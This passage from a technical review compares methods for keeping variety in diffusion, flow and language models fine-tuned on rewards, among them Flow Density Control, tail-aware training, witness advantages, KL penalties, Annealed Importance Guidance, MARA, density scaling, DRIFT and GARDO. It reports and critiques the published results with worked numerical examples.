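where D is any measure of distance from the reference model. The algorithm repeats two steps. It estimates the first variation of G at the current generator, then runs an ordinary KL-penalised fine-tuning with that function as the reward and the current generator as the reference. Any existing fine-tuning method can do the second step. De Santi and colleagues use Adjoint Matching, which trains a flow model on the gradient of a reward.

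The entropy bonus contains log p(x), which is hard to compute for an image, but Adjoint Matching needs only its gradient with respect to the image. A diffusion model's denoising network already estimates this gradient, and for a flow model it can be calculated from the predicted velocity. Among the objectives the paper lists, only the Rényi divergences, a family related to KL, require an estimate of the probability itself.

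There are two convergence guarantees. One applies when G is concave, meaning that a mixture of two generators is worth at least the average of their separate values. It also assumes that every first variation is exact and every fine-tuning run reaches its optimum. After K rounds, the generator then falls short of the best possible value of G by at most

(L − l)/K · KL(p* ‖ p_ref)

where p* is the optimal distribution, and L and l are upper and lower bounds on how strongly G curves. The penalty weight η has to equal L. In the two-output example, L and l both equal λ, so the bound is zero, and setting η = 0.1 does reach the limit in a single step. Setting η = 0.05 makes the share of A jump between 90% and 45% forever, because each step overshoots.

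De Santi and colleagues acknowledge that exact estimates are unrealistic. Their second guarantee allows errors and objectives that aren't concave, but the errors must vanish and the steps must shrink over an unlimited number of rounds. Even then, the method is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective, and this may be far from the best solution. Neither theorem guarantees much for a run of two rounds, the number used in several of the experiments.

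The clearest results come from two-dimensional toy problems. In one, a low-cost region contains narrow strips of extreme cost, and the aim is to lower the average cost of the worst 1% of samples. Over five random seeds, that average was 257 before training, 225 after ordinary fine-tuning, 221 after one round of Flow Density Control and 90 after two. In a run with smaller steps, it fell unevenly, from 254 to 241, 167, 289, 271, 85 and 97 over six rounds. In a second problem, where the aim was to raise the average reward of the best 1%, two rounds raised it from 60 to 453, but with a standard deviation of 250 between seeds.

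For images, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a single prompt, "A creative bridge design." The objective was entropy with a weak KL penalty, and training took two rounds and 100 gradient steps. In a sample of 100 images, the Vendi score and the match to the prompt were better than the original model's. The method can therefore run on a real image generator, but this experiment didn't test whether it protects variety during preference training, because the objective contained no preference reward and the only comparison was with the original model.

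Entropy is a risky objective for images because pure noise has the highest entropy, so the KL penalty and early stopping have to keep the images recognisable. A measure of variety based on embeddings or named styles would be closer to what people notice, but it would depend on the encoder or the list of styles.

Other researchers have since applied first variations to the penalty. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) argues that the usual KL penalties constrain the sampling steps, while diversity is a property of the finished outputs. It adds to each sample's reward a correction that depends on the current output distribution, and reports that generators stay closer to the original distribution at the same reward, with little extra computation.

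### Training on the best or worst outputs

Flow Density Control costs as much as several fine-tuning runs. For tail objectives, one run is enough, as Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, show. Let τ be the share of outputs in the tail. The mean score of the worst τ, known as conditional value at risk, can be written as

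max over t of { t − (1/τ)·E[ max(t − r(x), 0) ] }

The best t is the score that separates the worst fraction τ of outputs from the rest. Once t is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average of per-sample rewards, and the solution under a KL penalty has a known formula, so one can search for the best threshold, t*, using only scores of outputs from the reference model. A single ordinary run then trains the generator on the reward −max(t* − r(x), 0)/τ, or max(r(x) − t*, 0)/τ for the upper tail. Wang and colleagues prove that a further round of Flow Density Control would leave the resulting upper-tail distribution unchanged.

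They also state that each threshold search has a single optimum, which is true for the upper tail but not always for the lower one. If half of the reference model's outputs score about 0 and half about 1, with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the search has a peak near each score. Stopping at the lower peak would leave the generator almost unchanged. Trying a grid of thresholds avoids this and takes little extra computation.

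Mixing generators affects the two tails differently. Suppose one generator always scores 1 and another always scores 0. In an equal mixture of the two, the best half of outputs averages 1 and the worst half averages 0, whereas averaging the generators' separate values gives 0.5 for either measure. As this example illustrates, the upper-tail mean is concave and the lower-tail mean is not, although the Flow Density Control paper classifies them the other way round. The stronger of the paper's two guarantees requires concavity, so it doesn't necessarily hold for the lower tail.

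The lower-tail reward is flat above the threshold t*, so the target distribution keeps all outputs above t* in the same proportions as the reference model. This might preserve variety. Wang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the score and τ = 0.2, giving each method 82 GPU-hours.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean of worst 20% | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
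| Before training | 0.271 | −1.147 | 0.350 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.852 | −0.370 | 0.306 |
| Flow Density Control, two rounds | 0.633 | −0.604 | 0.321 |
| Lower-tail fine-tuning | 0.850 | −0.306 | 0.289 |

The worst images improved and the average did not fall, but diversity dropped more than with ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to the removal of varied but poor images. Their explanation is plausible, but the DreamSim figure doesn't distinguish the loss of bad images from the loss of good ones. Measuring diversity only among images above the threshold would test the explanation.

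Upper-tail training instead risks concentrating probability on a few top-scoring outputs, including those that score highly by mistake. With τ = 0.1, every gap in reward above the threshold counts ten times as much, as if β were ten times lower there. In a test on molecules scored by their energy, the mean of the best 10% was 183 after upper-tail training and 167 after ordinary fine-tuning. The best molecule found scored 5,059. If it was among the 2,000 sampled in a test run, it alone added about 30 points to that run's upper-tail mean, more than the 16-point gap between the methods.

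### Which samples deserve the credit

In GRPO, researchers who can't work out a first variation can't replace it by scoring a group of outputs and giving every member that score. Equal rewards give every member an advantage of zero, so the generator learns nothing, however good or bad the group was.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) compare shared and separate scores in a setting where the right distribution is known. They prompt a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to draw from a distribution described in the prompt. The model can usually name the distribution and its parameters but samples from it badly. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gives heads a probability of 68%.

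One approach to making a shared score usable is to draw 256 samples for one prompt, split them into four subgroups of 64, and score each subgroup by how closely its frequencies match the target. Subtracting the average across subgroups leaves a crude signal, because the 256 samples receive at most four different values. The signal is also biased against rare outcomes. Suppose an outcome should appear once in a thousand draws. A subgroup that contains it once has a frequency of 1/64, too high by 0.015, while a subgroup without it is too low by only 0.001. The score can therefore favour a model that never produces the outcome.

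Their alternative, the witness advantage, gives each sample its own score:

Aᵢ = 2·[ q(xᵢ) − share of the other G − 1 samples with the same outcome ]

This is an estimate of a first variation. For the objective −Σ (p(x) − q(x))², the derivative is 2·(q(x) − p(x)), and the other samples supply the estimate of p(x). Here is one group of six samples, with outcomes a, a, a, b, c and one invalid answer:

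| | a (three samples) | b | c | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share among the other five samples | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Witness advantage | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After subtracting the group mean | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.27 |

Training makes b more likely and the invalid answer less likely. Leaving each sample out of its own count avoids a push toward fewer outcomes. Subtracting the group mean adds a push of the same size. With 64 samples, the push from subtracting the mean alone shifts the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two samples, the optimum is to produce the target's most common outcome every time.

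On 64 training distributions, the median distance from the target was 0.55 before training. It stayed at 0.55 with the shared score and fell to 0.13 with the witness advantage. A version that kept only the sign of the advantage, which shows that an outcome is too rare but not by how much, did nearly as well on these distributions. On distributions with many rare outcomes, it ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full version.

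The shared score did better on new families of distributions than on the training distributions, removing 25% to 31% of the error across several group sizes. The witness advantage removed 34% to 39% on the new families, but the confidence intervals overlapped at every group size. Separate credit therefore clearly helps a model fit the distributions it trains on, but its benefit for unfamiliar ones is less certain.

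Arabi and colleagues also trained a model on a reward for valid answers plus an entropy bonus, with no reference to the target. This made sampling worse than no training. After subtracting the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance, the median distance from the target rose from 0.48 to 0.66 on the training distributions. The result comes from one bonus weight, so it doesn't prove that diversity bonuses always hurt. The bonus hurt here because the untrained model was already too random on targets like the coin, which should almost always land tails, and more entropy moved it further from them.

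The witness advantage relies on counting identical outcomes, and two generated images are practically never identical. A similarity function k can replace exact matching:

Aᵢ = 2·[ average k(xᵢ, y) over target examples y − average k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the other samples xⱼ ]

An image then gets a higher reward if it resembles the target examples more closely than it resembles the rest of its group. Arabi and colleagues name free-form text as the next use for such a version but have not tested it. For images, its success would depend on whether k reflects the similarities people notice and on where the target examples come from.

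### Which distribution is wanted

These methods can move a generator toward almost any distribution, but someone has to choose which one. The right choice depends on how people use the generator, even when their tastes are fully known. Suppose 60% of users like photographs of dogs best, 30% watercolours and 10% cartoons. The table shows the chance that a random user gets at least one picture of their favourite kind if the generator samples each picture independently.

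| Generator's mixture | One picture shown | Four pictures shown |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 60% | 60% |
| 60% / 30% / 10%, matching users' tastes | 46% | 85% |
| One third of each | 33% | 80% |

Always producing the majority's favourite kind of picture satisfies the most users when each sees only one picture, but matching the mix of users' tastes works much better when each sees four. Including at least one picture of each kind in every set of four would satisfy every user, but that requires choosing the four pictures together.

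The effect of giving each kind of output an equal share depends on how developers define the kinds, so equal shares aren't neutral. If photographs are one of three kinds and developers split them into colour and black-and-white, their share rises from a third to a half. De Santi and colleagues suggest that maximising entropy could remove bias from a generator by spreading its probability more evenly, which assumes that people want an even spread. For a prompt such as "a doctor", developers might match the proportions of men and women among doctors today, or among doctors in the user's country, or make men and women equally common. Choosing between these options requires a judgement about what a picture of a doctor is for, which preference data on single pictures can't settle.

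Keeping the reference model's proportions is also a choice, and it lets whoever assembled the training data determine them. Surveys can provide target proportions for questions of opinion, but a developer still has to decide whose answers to count.

Users could make some of these decisions themselves. Arabi and colleagues trained models that take the distribution from the prompt. Training on urn draws and opinion surveys removed 61% to 72% of the error on an unfamiliar task about different groups' book preferences. An image generator with the same ability could follow a request for mostly photographs with an occasional cartoon. But most prompts don't specify proportions, so the developer would still have to set a default.

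## Keeping diversity while training on per-sample rewards

Most developers have no target distribution to train on, only a reward model that scores one output at a time. They can lose less variety without replacing that reward model. Some methods keep the generator closer to the reference model. Others change the target distribution, reward differences within a group of samples, or restore variety when sampling from the trained generator.

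### Setting the KL penalty

A KL penalty prevented collapse under PickScore in the Flow-GRPO experiments. But developers have to choose its strength before training, and the value that suited SDXL was far too high for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jena and colleagues found this by trying eight strengths between 0.1 and 50 on both generators, which share a basic architecture but differ in size. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so trying all eight strengths for one generator and one reward took 256 GPU-hours.

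A penalty may be more effective than these runs suggest. Jena and colleagues trained with a version of DRaFT that backpropagates only through the last denoising step, and they computed the penalty's gradient the same way. The penalty therefore acted directly only on that step, when the image's composition is already settled.

With policy gradients, a penalty can preserve nearly all the variety but slow training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Without a penalty, GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but a diversity score based on embedding distances fell from 21.8 to 15.6, and the score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, diversity stayed at 21.7 and HPSv3 rose to 10.17, but GenEval reached only 0.81. The penalised run also omitted GRPO's division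 by the standard deviation, but this made little difference by itself, since diversity was 15.9 with neither the division nor a penalty.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that a penalty preserved much less diversity when they trained the same generator on PickScore. The Vendi score fell from 72.7 to 36.2 without a penalty and to 39.1 with one. This may be partly because GenEval gives the same score to many different images, so the generator can vary its images without losing reward, while PickScore ranks every image above or below every other. A penalty strong enough for GenEval can be far too weak for PickScore.

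### Scaling the update after training

LoRA scaling avoids the repeated runs. LoRA training leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of changes to them, so a developer can apply only a fraction α′ of those changes:

θ = θ_base + α′·θ_LoRA

Setting α′ = 1 gives the tuned generator, and α′ = 0 gives the original. Jena and colleagues show that training with a penalty of strength α on distance from the original weights would produce the same scaled weights, where α′ = 1/(1 + α). Halving the changes corresponds to α = 1. The proof assumes that the training loss is a simple bowl with the tuned weights at the bottom, and that the bowl extends back to the original weights. That is unlikely after a long run or one that the developer stopped early, so in practice scaling probably behaves only somewhat like a penalty.

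Neither LoRA scaling nor the KL penalty was reliably better in tests. LoRA scaling tended to give more diversity at the same reward for models trained on PickScore, while the KL penalty tended to give more for models trained on HPS. Scaling needs no extra computation, but it weakens the fine-tuned behaviour at every denoising step, including the late steps that add the style people liked.

### Why early denoising steps decide the composition

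Suppose a generator can make only two images, which differ in a single pixel with a value of −1 in one and +1 in the other. At noise level t, flow matching shrinks the pixel's value by a factor of 1 − t and adds noise with standard deviation t. Someone who sees only the noisy pixel can guess which image it belongs to with an accuracy of

Φ( (1 − t) / t )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guess is right 54% of the time at t = 0.9, 84% at t = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at t = 0.2. Near the start of sampling, either image is still possible. Near the end, the choice has been made, and the remaining steps can only clean up the image.

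The sampler determines larger differences earlier. If the two images differ in 100 pixels, the number inside Φ is ten times as large, and the guess is already right 87% of the time at t = 0.9. Whether a dog faces left or right affects thousands of pixels, so the sampler determines the direction in the first few steps and the texture of the fur only late in sampling.

Jena and colleagues confirm this in a one-dimensional simulation with two narrow peaks. When they restarted sampling from a very noisy point, the results covered both peaks, but from a point with little noise they reached only the nearest one. A tuned generator can therefore lose variety if its first steps move every starting noise toward the same composition, and its later steps cannot undo that.

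### Annealed Importance Guidance

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), the method that Jena and colleagues propose, lets the original network choose the composition and the tuned network finish the image. At each step, the sampler blends the two networks' predictions:

prediction = γ(t)·base + (1 − γ(t))·tuned, with γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

Here t counts down from T, where the image is pure noise, to 0. The exponent p sets how long the original network dominates the blend, and the table shows that network's share.

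| Sampling completed | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 75% | 25% | 44% | 76% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer or user can change p without retraining, but each sampling step needs a prediction from both networks, which roughly doubles the computation.

Jena and colleagues compared AIG with the KL penalty and LoRA scaling on both generators and both rewards. They plotted reward against several measures of closeness to the original model's images, none of which they had used in training. AIG gave the best trade-off in all four combinations, although its lead was smaller with HPS than with PickScore. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people found sets of nine AIG images more varied and of higher quality than sets from ordinary DRaFT. That study left out the KL penalty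 and LoRA scaling, so it shows only that AIG is better than training with no protection. Sorokin and colleagues also found that AIG increased variety in a generator tuned with ReFL.

AIG works only if there is a high-scoring image near each composition the original network produces. This is usually true when the reward measures style. But if the prompt specifies four dogs and the original network lays out three, the tuned network takes over too late to add another. Accordingly, Jena and colleagues saw large gains in quality but no significant gain in how well images matched their prompts.

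### Giving every good output the same probability

AIG and the KL penalty both keep the original model's habits, including its neglect of good but rare outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target distribution instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards in each batch as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which an output counts as good.
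2. Among the good outputs in the batch, pick the one that the reference model finds most probable. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good output x with r(z) + β·[log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(x)].
4. Leave the rewards of all other outputs unchanged, and train as usual with a KL penalty of strength β.

The rarer a good output is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. The bonus is just large enough to cancel the reference model's preference, because the KL-penalised target multiplies p_ref(x) by e^(r/β), and p_ref(x) drops out of the product. All good outputs then have the same target probability. Here is the method applied to the three outputs that collapsed onto output 3 at β = 0.01, with τ = 0.8:

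| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| MARA reward, β = 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.979 |
| MARA reward, β = 0.01 | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.818 |
| MARA target, either β | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If output 3 were a bad picture with a reward of 0.2, it would get no bonus. At β = 0.1, outputs 1 and 2 would each get almost half of the probability and output 3 about 0.02%. The result depends heavily on the threshold τ. With the original rewards and τ = 0.85, only output 3 counts as good, its reward stays at 0.9, and the target collapses as before. When the reward's range is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting τ to a high percentile of each batch's rewards.

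In an experiment with random numbers, nearly all ordinary runs ended up producing only 1 or only 2, while many MARA runs learned to produce both about equally often. The results on open-ended text are less clear. Before Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts, it gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer. The average was 3.96 after training with GRPO and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity measured with text embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with GRPO, and MARA did no better, at 0.186 and 0.193.

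This work includes no tests on images, where the method faces two obstacles. The bonus requires log p_ref(x), which is hard to compute for a finished image. It also removes the reference model's protection against mistakes in the reward. There are far more possible absurd images than good ones, and if the reward model scores an absurd image above the threshold, MARA's target makes it as common as a good one, however unlikely it is under the reference model.

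### Dividing the reward by how common an output is

Inverse probability scaling (IPS), the correction that Sinha and colleagues propose, needs no reference model. It divides each reward by the share of the group that has the same outcome:

r̃(x) = r(x) / max( p̂(x), ε )

Here p̂(x) is that share, and ε is a small floor that keeps rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. An outcome that is twice as common receives twice as many updates, each half as large, so the advantage of being common disappears. In the simple model with one adjustable number zᵢ per outcome, the learning rule becomes

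dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ·Σₖ rₖ

Training stops when pᵢ equals rᵢ divided by the sum of all rewards. The three outputs in the table would get 32%, 32% and 36%.

A target proportional to reward has two drawbacks that the KL-penalised target lacks. First, it depends on where the reward's zero lies. Subtracting 0.7 from all three scores leaves the differences between them unchanged, but the shares become 25%, 25% and 50%. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to choose one arbitrarily. Second, many low-reward outputs can together take a large share. If there are ten good kinds of output with a reward of 1 and a thousand bad kinds with a reward of 0.01, half of all outputs will be bad. The method is therefore safest with pass/fail rewards, where failures get a reward of exactly zero.

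Sinha and colleagues used rewards of that kind in their main language-model tests. They asked Gemma-3 4B for answers to puzzles with several valid solutions and measured the share of solutions it found. On causal graphs, the share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with their method. It rose from 32% to 90% on block structures and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. The causal-graph result is the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. The other combinations ranged from 18% to 42% with no clear pattern, so the method may need tuning for each task.

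Counting identical outcomes is useless for images, since no two are the same. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a sum of similarities:

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp( −‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² / (2h²) ), and r̃ᵢ = rᵢ / ρᵢ

where yᵢ is the embedding of image i, and the sum covers every image in the group, including i. The width h decides what counts as similar. Two images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the same prompt are typically about 41 units apart in the embedding the team uses. At h = 20, each adds 0.12 to the other's density, while an exact copy adds 1. At h = 10, it adds almost nothing, so the rewards hardly change.

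For example, a group of eight pictures might contain six near copies that each score 4.5, a very different picture that also scores 4.5, and another different one that scores 2. If different pictures have no similarity, the scaled rewards are 0.75 for each copy, 4.5 for the unusual picture that scored 4.5, and 2 for the one that scored 2. GRPO then gives them advantages of −0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, respectively. Training therefore makes the picture that scored 2 more common and the six copies less common, even though the copies scored 4.5. This is the right direction if the target is proportional to reward, but it may not be what users want.

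In a navigation test, an agent earned rewards for stopping near any of four equally good points. When trained with GRPO, it went to the same point every time. With density scaling, it went to each point between 23.6% and 25.8% of the time, close to the target of an even split.

For images, Shekhawat and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged and trained a small language model to rewrite its prompts. One reward was pass/fail, and an image passed if its CLIP similarity to the original prompt exceeded 0.2. The other combined CLIP similarity with the gain in aesthetic score. The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on prompts from the COCO dataset. CADS, a method that needs no training, adds noise to the prompt's embedding during sampling.

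| Method | Image Vendi score | CLIP similarity | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 8.60 | 0.27 | 21.53 |
| CADS | 12.93 | 0.26 | 20.86 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 8.76 | 0.24 | 20.92 |
| Density scaling, combined reward | 13.04 | 0.24 | 20.80 |
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | 9.47 | 0.26 | 21.24 |
| Density scaling, pass/fail reward | 20.13 | 0.22 | 20.34 |

With the pass/fail reward, the Vendi score more than doubled, but CLIP similarity fell almost to the threshold. This is expected, because an image that barely passes gets the same reward as one that fits the prompt perfectly. With the combined reward, density scaling produced about as much variety as CADS, with slightly lower CLIP similarity. The published results leave out the aesthetic score, so they don't show whether training raised it above what CADS achieves. The team used the same encoder, DINOv2, to compute both the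 density and the Vendi score. But the rewritten prompts also became more varied according to a separate text encoder, so the gain does not come only from exploiting DINOv2.

### GFlowNet training

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, also aim to sample outputs in proportion to their reward, but use a different method. They treat probability like water flowing through a network of pipes. The flow into each intermediate state must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished output must match its reward. Training reduces violations of these rules rather than maximising an average score.

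In the navigation test, a GFlowNet reached all four points, with shares from 18.7% to 31.8%. It matched the fine shape of the target better than density scaling did, but divided the probability among the points less evenly. It helped less with images. When a GFlowNet rewrote COCO prompts under the combined reward, the Vendi score was 8.74, no better than GRPO's, although CLIP similarity was higher, at 0.26. On Lexica, a collection of prompts by users of image generators, its Vendi score was 11.69, against GRPO's 9.81.

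Nabla-GFlowNet applies the idea to the image generator itself and uses the gradient of the reward. Its target is the pretrained distribution reweighted by reward, the same kind of target that a KL penalty produces. As this similarity would suggest, Liu and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the Vendi score was 38.9 for Nabla-GFlowNet and 39.1 for penalised GRPO.

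### Bonuses for difference within a group

GRPO already samples several images per prompt, so it can easily give more credit to those that differ from the rest. DiverseGRPO (2026) clusters similar images within each prompt's group and uses these clusters in its updates. It also strengthens the KL penalty early in generation, when the composition is not yet settled.

DRIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, pays a bonus for distance. An image's bonus is its average squared distance from the other images in its group, measured with DreamSim embeddings. The method caps the bonus, so that a broken image cannot earn a fortune by being unlike everything else. It then normalises rewards and bonuses separately and adds the results:

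A = A_reward + λ·A_diversity

Liu and colleagues present a theorem that the bonus leaves the best generator unchanged. It relies on a classic result about rewards that cancel out over a sequence of steps. In DRIFT they don't cancel, because the diversity of the finished image remains as a bonus at the end. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, which is fortunate. If it did, the best generator would still be the one that always makes the single highest-scoring picture, and the bonus could only delay collapse.

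DRIFT adds noise to the prompt's embedding, with more in the early denoising steps. It also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that are most alike. Surprisingly, training on similar images increased both variety and reward in a direct test. With 16 images per prompt, training on the eight most similar gave a DreamSim distance of 0.582 and a reward of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 for training on all 16.

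Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to removing outliers. Another possible reason is that similar images usually share a style. If a group contains only watercolours, GRPO learns which watercolours are better and gets no signal to replace photographs with watercolours. Tracking the proportion of each style during training would distinguish the two explanations. The selection step made training 28% slower.

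The table compares several methods trained on PickScore. Liu and colleagues rescaled the reward to run from 0 to 1 and generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts.

| Method | SD 1.5: reward | DreamSim | Vendi | SD 3.5: reward | DreamSim | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 |
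| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.457 | 42.1 | 0.85 | 0.444 | 43.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.450 | 41.4 | 0.86 | 0.440 | 42.6 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 |

DRIFT has the highest reward and the most variety among the trained generators, but the size of its lead in variety depends on the measure. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its DreamSim distance is 25% above that of GARDO, the next best, while its Vendi score is only 3% above that of GRPO with a KL penalty. The Vendi score is the fairer test because DRIFT trains on DreamSim. By this measure, DRIFT still lost about 40% of each original generator's variety. When the reward was HPS, DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score than DRIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (48.7 against 45.9).

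The Vendi scores must also come from images pooled across several prompts, rather than from averaging per-prompt scores, because 40 images can't score above 40. Pooling mixes variety within prompts with variety across them.

It is also strange that GRPO, which optimises only the reward, ended with a much lower reward than DRIFT. DRIFT may make optimisation easier, or the GRPO runs may have stopped well short of the reward they could have reached. A high PickScore doesn't establish that people prefer the images, and neither do the other automatic measures in this comparison.

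### Penalising only doubtful rewards

GARDO starts from the observation that a KL penalty holds back good images along with hacked ones. He and colleagues apply it only where they distrust the reward. They score each image with the training reward and with two other reward models, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward, and compare how it ranks:

U = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two)

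If an image beats 95% of the batch on legible lettering but an average of only 25% on the other scores, its U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and it is probably a reward hack. The KL penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest U.

The reference model also changes during training, with the generator's current version replacing it whenever the generator has drifted past a set distance, or after 100 steps at most. These resets keep the penalty from stalling progress, but they also weaken the penalty over time. If every round reached its target, k rounds would multiply the original distribution by e^(r/β) k times, which is the same as dividing β by k. Over 2,000 steps there are at least 20 resets, so a β of 0.04 could end up acting like 0.002. Real rounds fall short of their targets, but the resets still weaken the penalty.

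GARDO's first two changes don't reward variety, so it adds a third. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group and leaves negative advantages alone. A poor image therefore can't gain by being unusual, which avoids the problem with dividing rewards by density. However, exact copies of an excellent image get zero advantage. He and colleagues say the step amplifies the advantage of diverse images, but the published formula mostly shrinks it. Cosine distances between images for one prompt average about 0.2, and the nearest neighbour is closer than average, so a typical good image keeps less than a fifth of its advantage while bad images keep their full negative advantage.

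These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on GenEval:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The selective penalty gave most of the protection of an ordinary penalty without slowing training. The diversity step raised variety above the original generator's, but both this step and the final diversity score used DINOv3 embeddings. The images remained slightly worse than before on HPSv3, which is independent of the training. The aesthetic score and ImageReward also held up, but He and colleagues list them as unseen measures even though both were used in deciding which images to penalise.

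GARDO's gain in diversity did not carry over to other settings. With DiffusionNFT, a training method that doesn't use likelihoods, adding GARDO reduced diversity from 21.8 to 14.6, still above the 13.9 with an ordinary penalty. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues that used PickScore as the reward, GARDO lost about 40% of the Vendi score. Images can vary freely under GenEval as long as the right objects appear, whereas PickScore gives a lower reward for every departure from the highest-scoring style. A multiplier on positive advantages may be too weak to offset that.

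GARDO adds little computation to ordinary GRPO because its two extra reward models are small. A step took about 49 seconds on eight A800 GPUs, so the 2,000 steps on GenEval used roughly 220 GPU-hours. Keeping the overhead low would be harder for video, since good video reward models are much larger.

### Training only the late steps, or adding noise at the end

If early steps decide the composition, developers can also leave them out of training. Barceló and colleagues (2024) fine-tune only the later denoising steps, which change low-level features, so the generator keeps its original range of compositions. ImageReFL similarly uses the original model for the early steps. Like AIG, both methods leave the generator unable to learn to put the right number of objects in a scene, because its early steps aren't retrained.

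CADS adds strong noise to the prompt's embedding at the start of sampling and gradually removes it, without changing the model's weights. This makes the composition depend less on the exact prompt. On the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CADS raised the DreamSim distance from 0.647 to 0.687 and lowered the rescaled PickScore from 0.17 to 0.16.

Noise of this kind does not seem to restore diversity to a generator that has already collapsed. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with and without noise in the prompts, and sampled from each version with and without it. Adding noise during training increased diversity by 3% to 15%, depending on the measure, and the benefit remained when they sampled without noise. Adding noise only during sampling made no noticeable difference. A collapsed generator probably produces the same picture for many slightly different prompts.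 AIG and LoRA scaling can restore diversity after training because they bring back the original network, whose outputs are still varied.

### How far the results can be compared

The studies differ in what they trained, which rewards they used, and whether they graded variety with the same measure they trained on.

| Method | Image generators and rewards | Diversity measure also used in training? | Extra cost |
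|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | SD 1.4 and SDXL, PickScore and HPS | No | A new run for each strength |
| LoRA scaling | The same | No | None |
| AIG | The same | No | Two networks at each sampling step |
| MARA | None | No | Reference log-probabilities |
| IPS | None | Yes, distinct outcomes | Negligible |
| Density scaling | SD 1.4 with trained prompts, two rewards | Yes, DINOv2 | Comparing all pairs in a group |
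| DRIFT | SD 1.5 and SD 3.5, PickScore and HPS | Partly: DreamSim, but not Vendi or recall | 28% more training time for selection |
| GARDO | SD 3.5, GenEval and lettering | Yes, DINOv3 | Two small reward models |

AIG, KL penalties and DRIFT have been tested on two generators and two preference models, but the separate tests of DRIFT's image selection and prompt noise used only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore. The density-scaling results come from a single image generator, and GARDO's diversity figures come from a different one. He et al. also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS and found better scores on other reward models than with penalised Flow-GRPO.

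A KL penalty, LoRA scaling and AIG can at best restore the original generator's variety, so a developer who is happy with its mix of styles has little reason to start with anything else. Of these, LoRA scaling and AIG need the least training to explore, because a developer can try every setting on one trained generator. Making good but rare outputs more common requires a changed target or a group bonus, and the developer must then rely on an embedding to capture the differences that matter. The DRIFT and GARDO studies both include comparisons with penalised GRPO, but none of these studies uses human judgments of variety to compare AIG with DRIFT on the same generator at the same reward level.

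## Training on rewards that score a set of outputs

A set of outputs gets a single reward, but training needs a signal for each output. The simplest solution is to give every output the score of its set, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2024 with Stable Diffusion 2. They generated 16 portraits per prompt, used a classifier to sort them into four skin tones, and gave all 16 the same reward, which was higher the closer the set was to an even split (statistical parity). On portraits of people in 100 occupations, the distance from an even split fell from 0.556 to 0.453.

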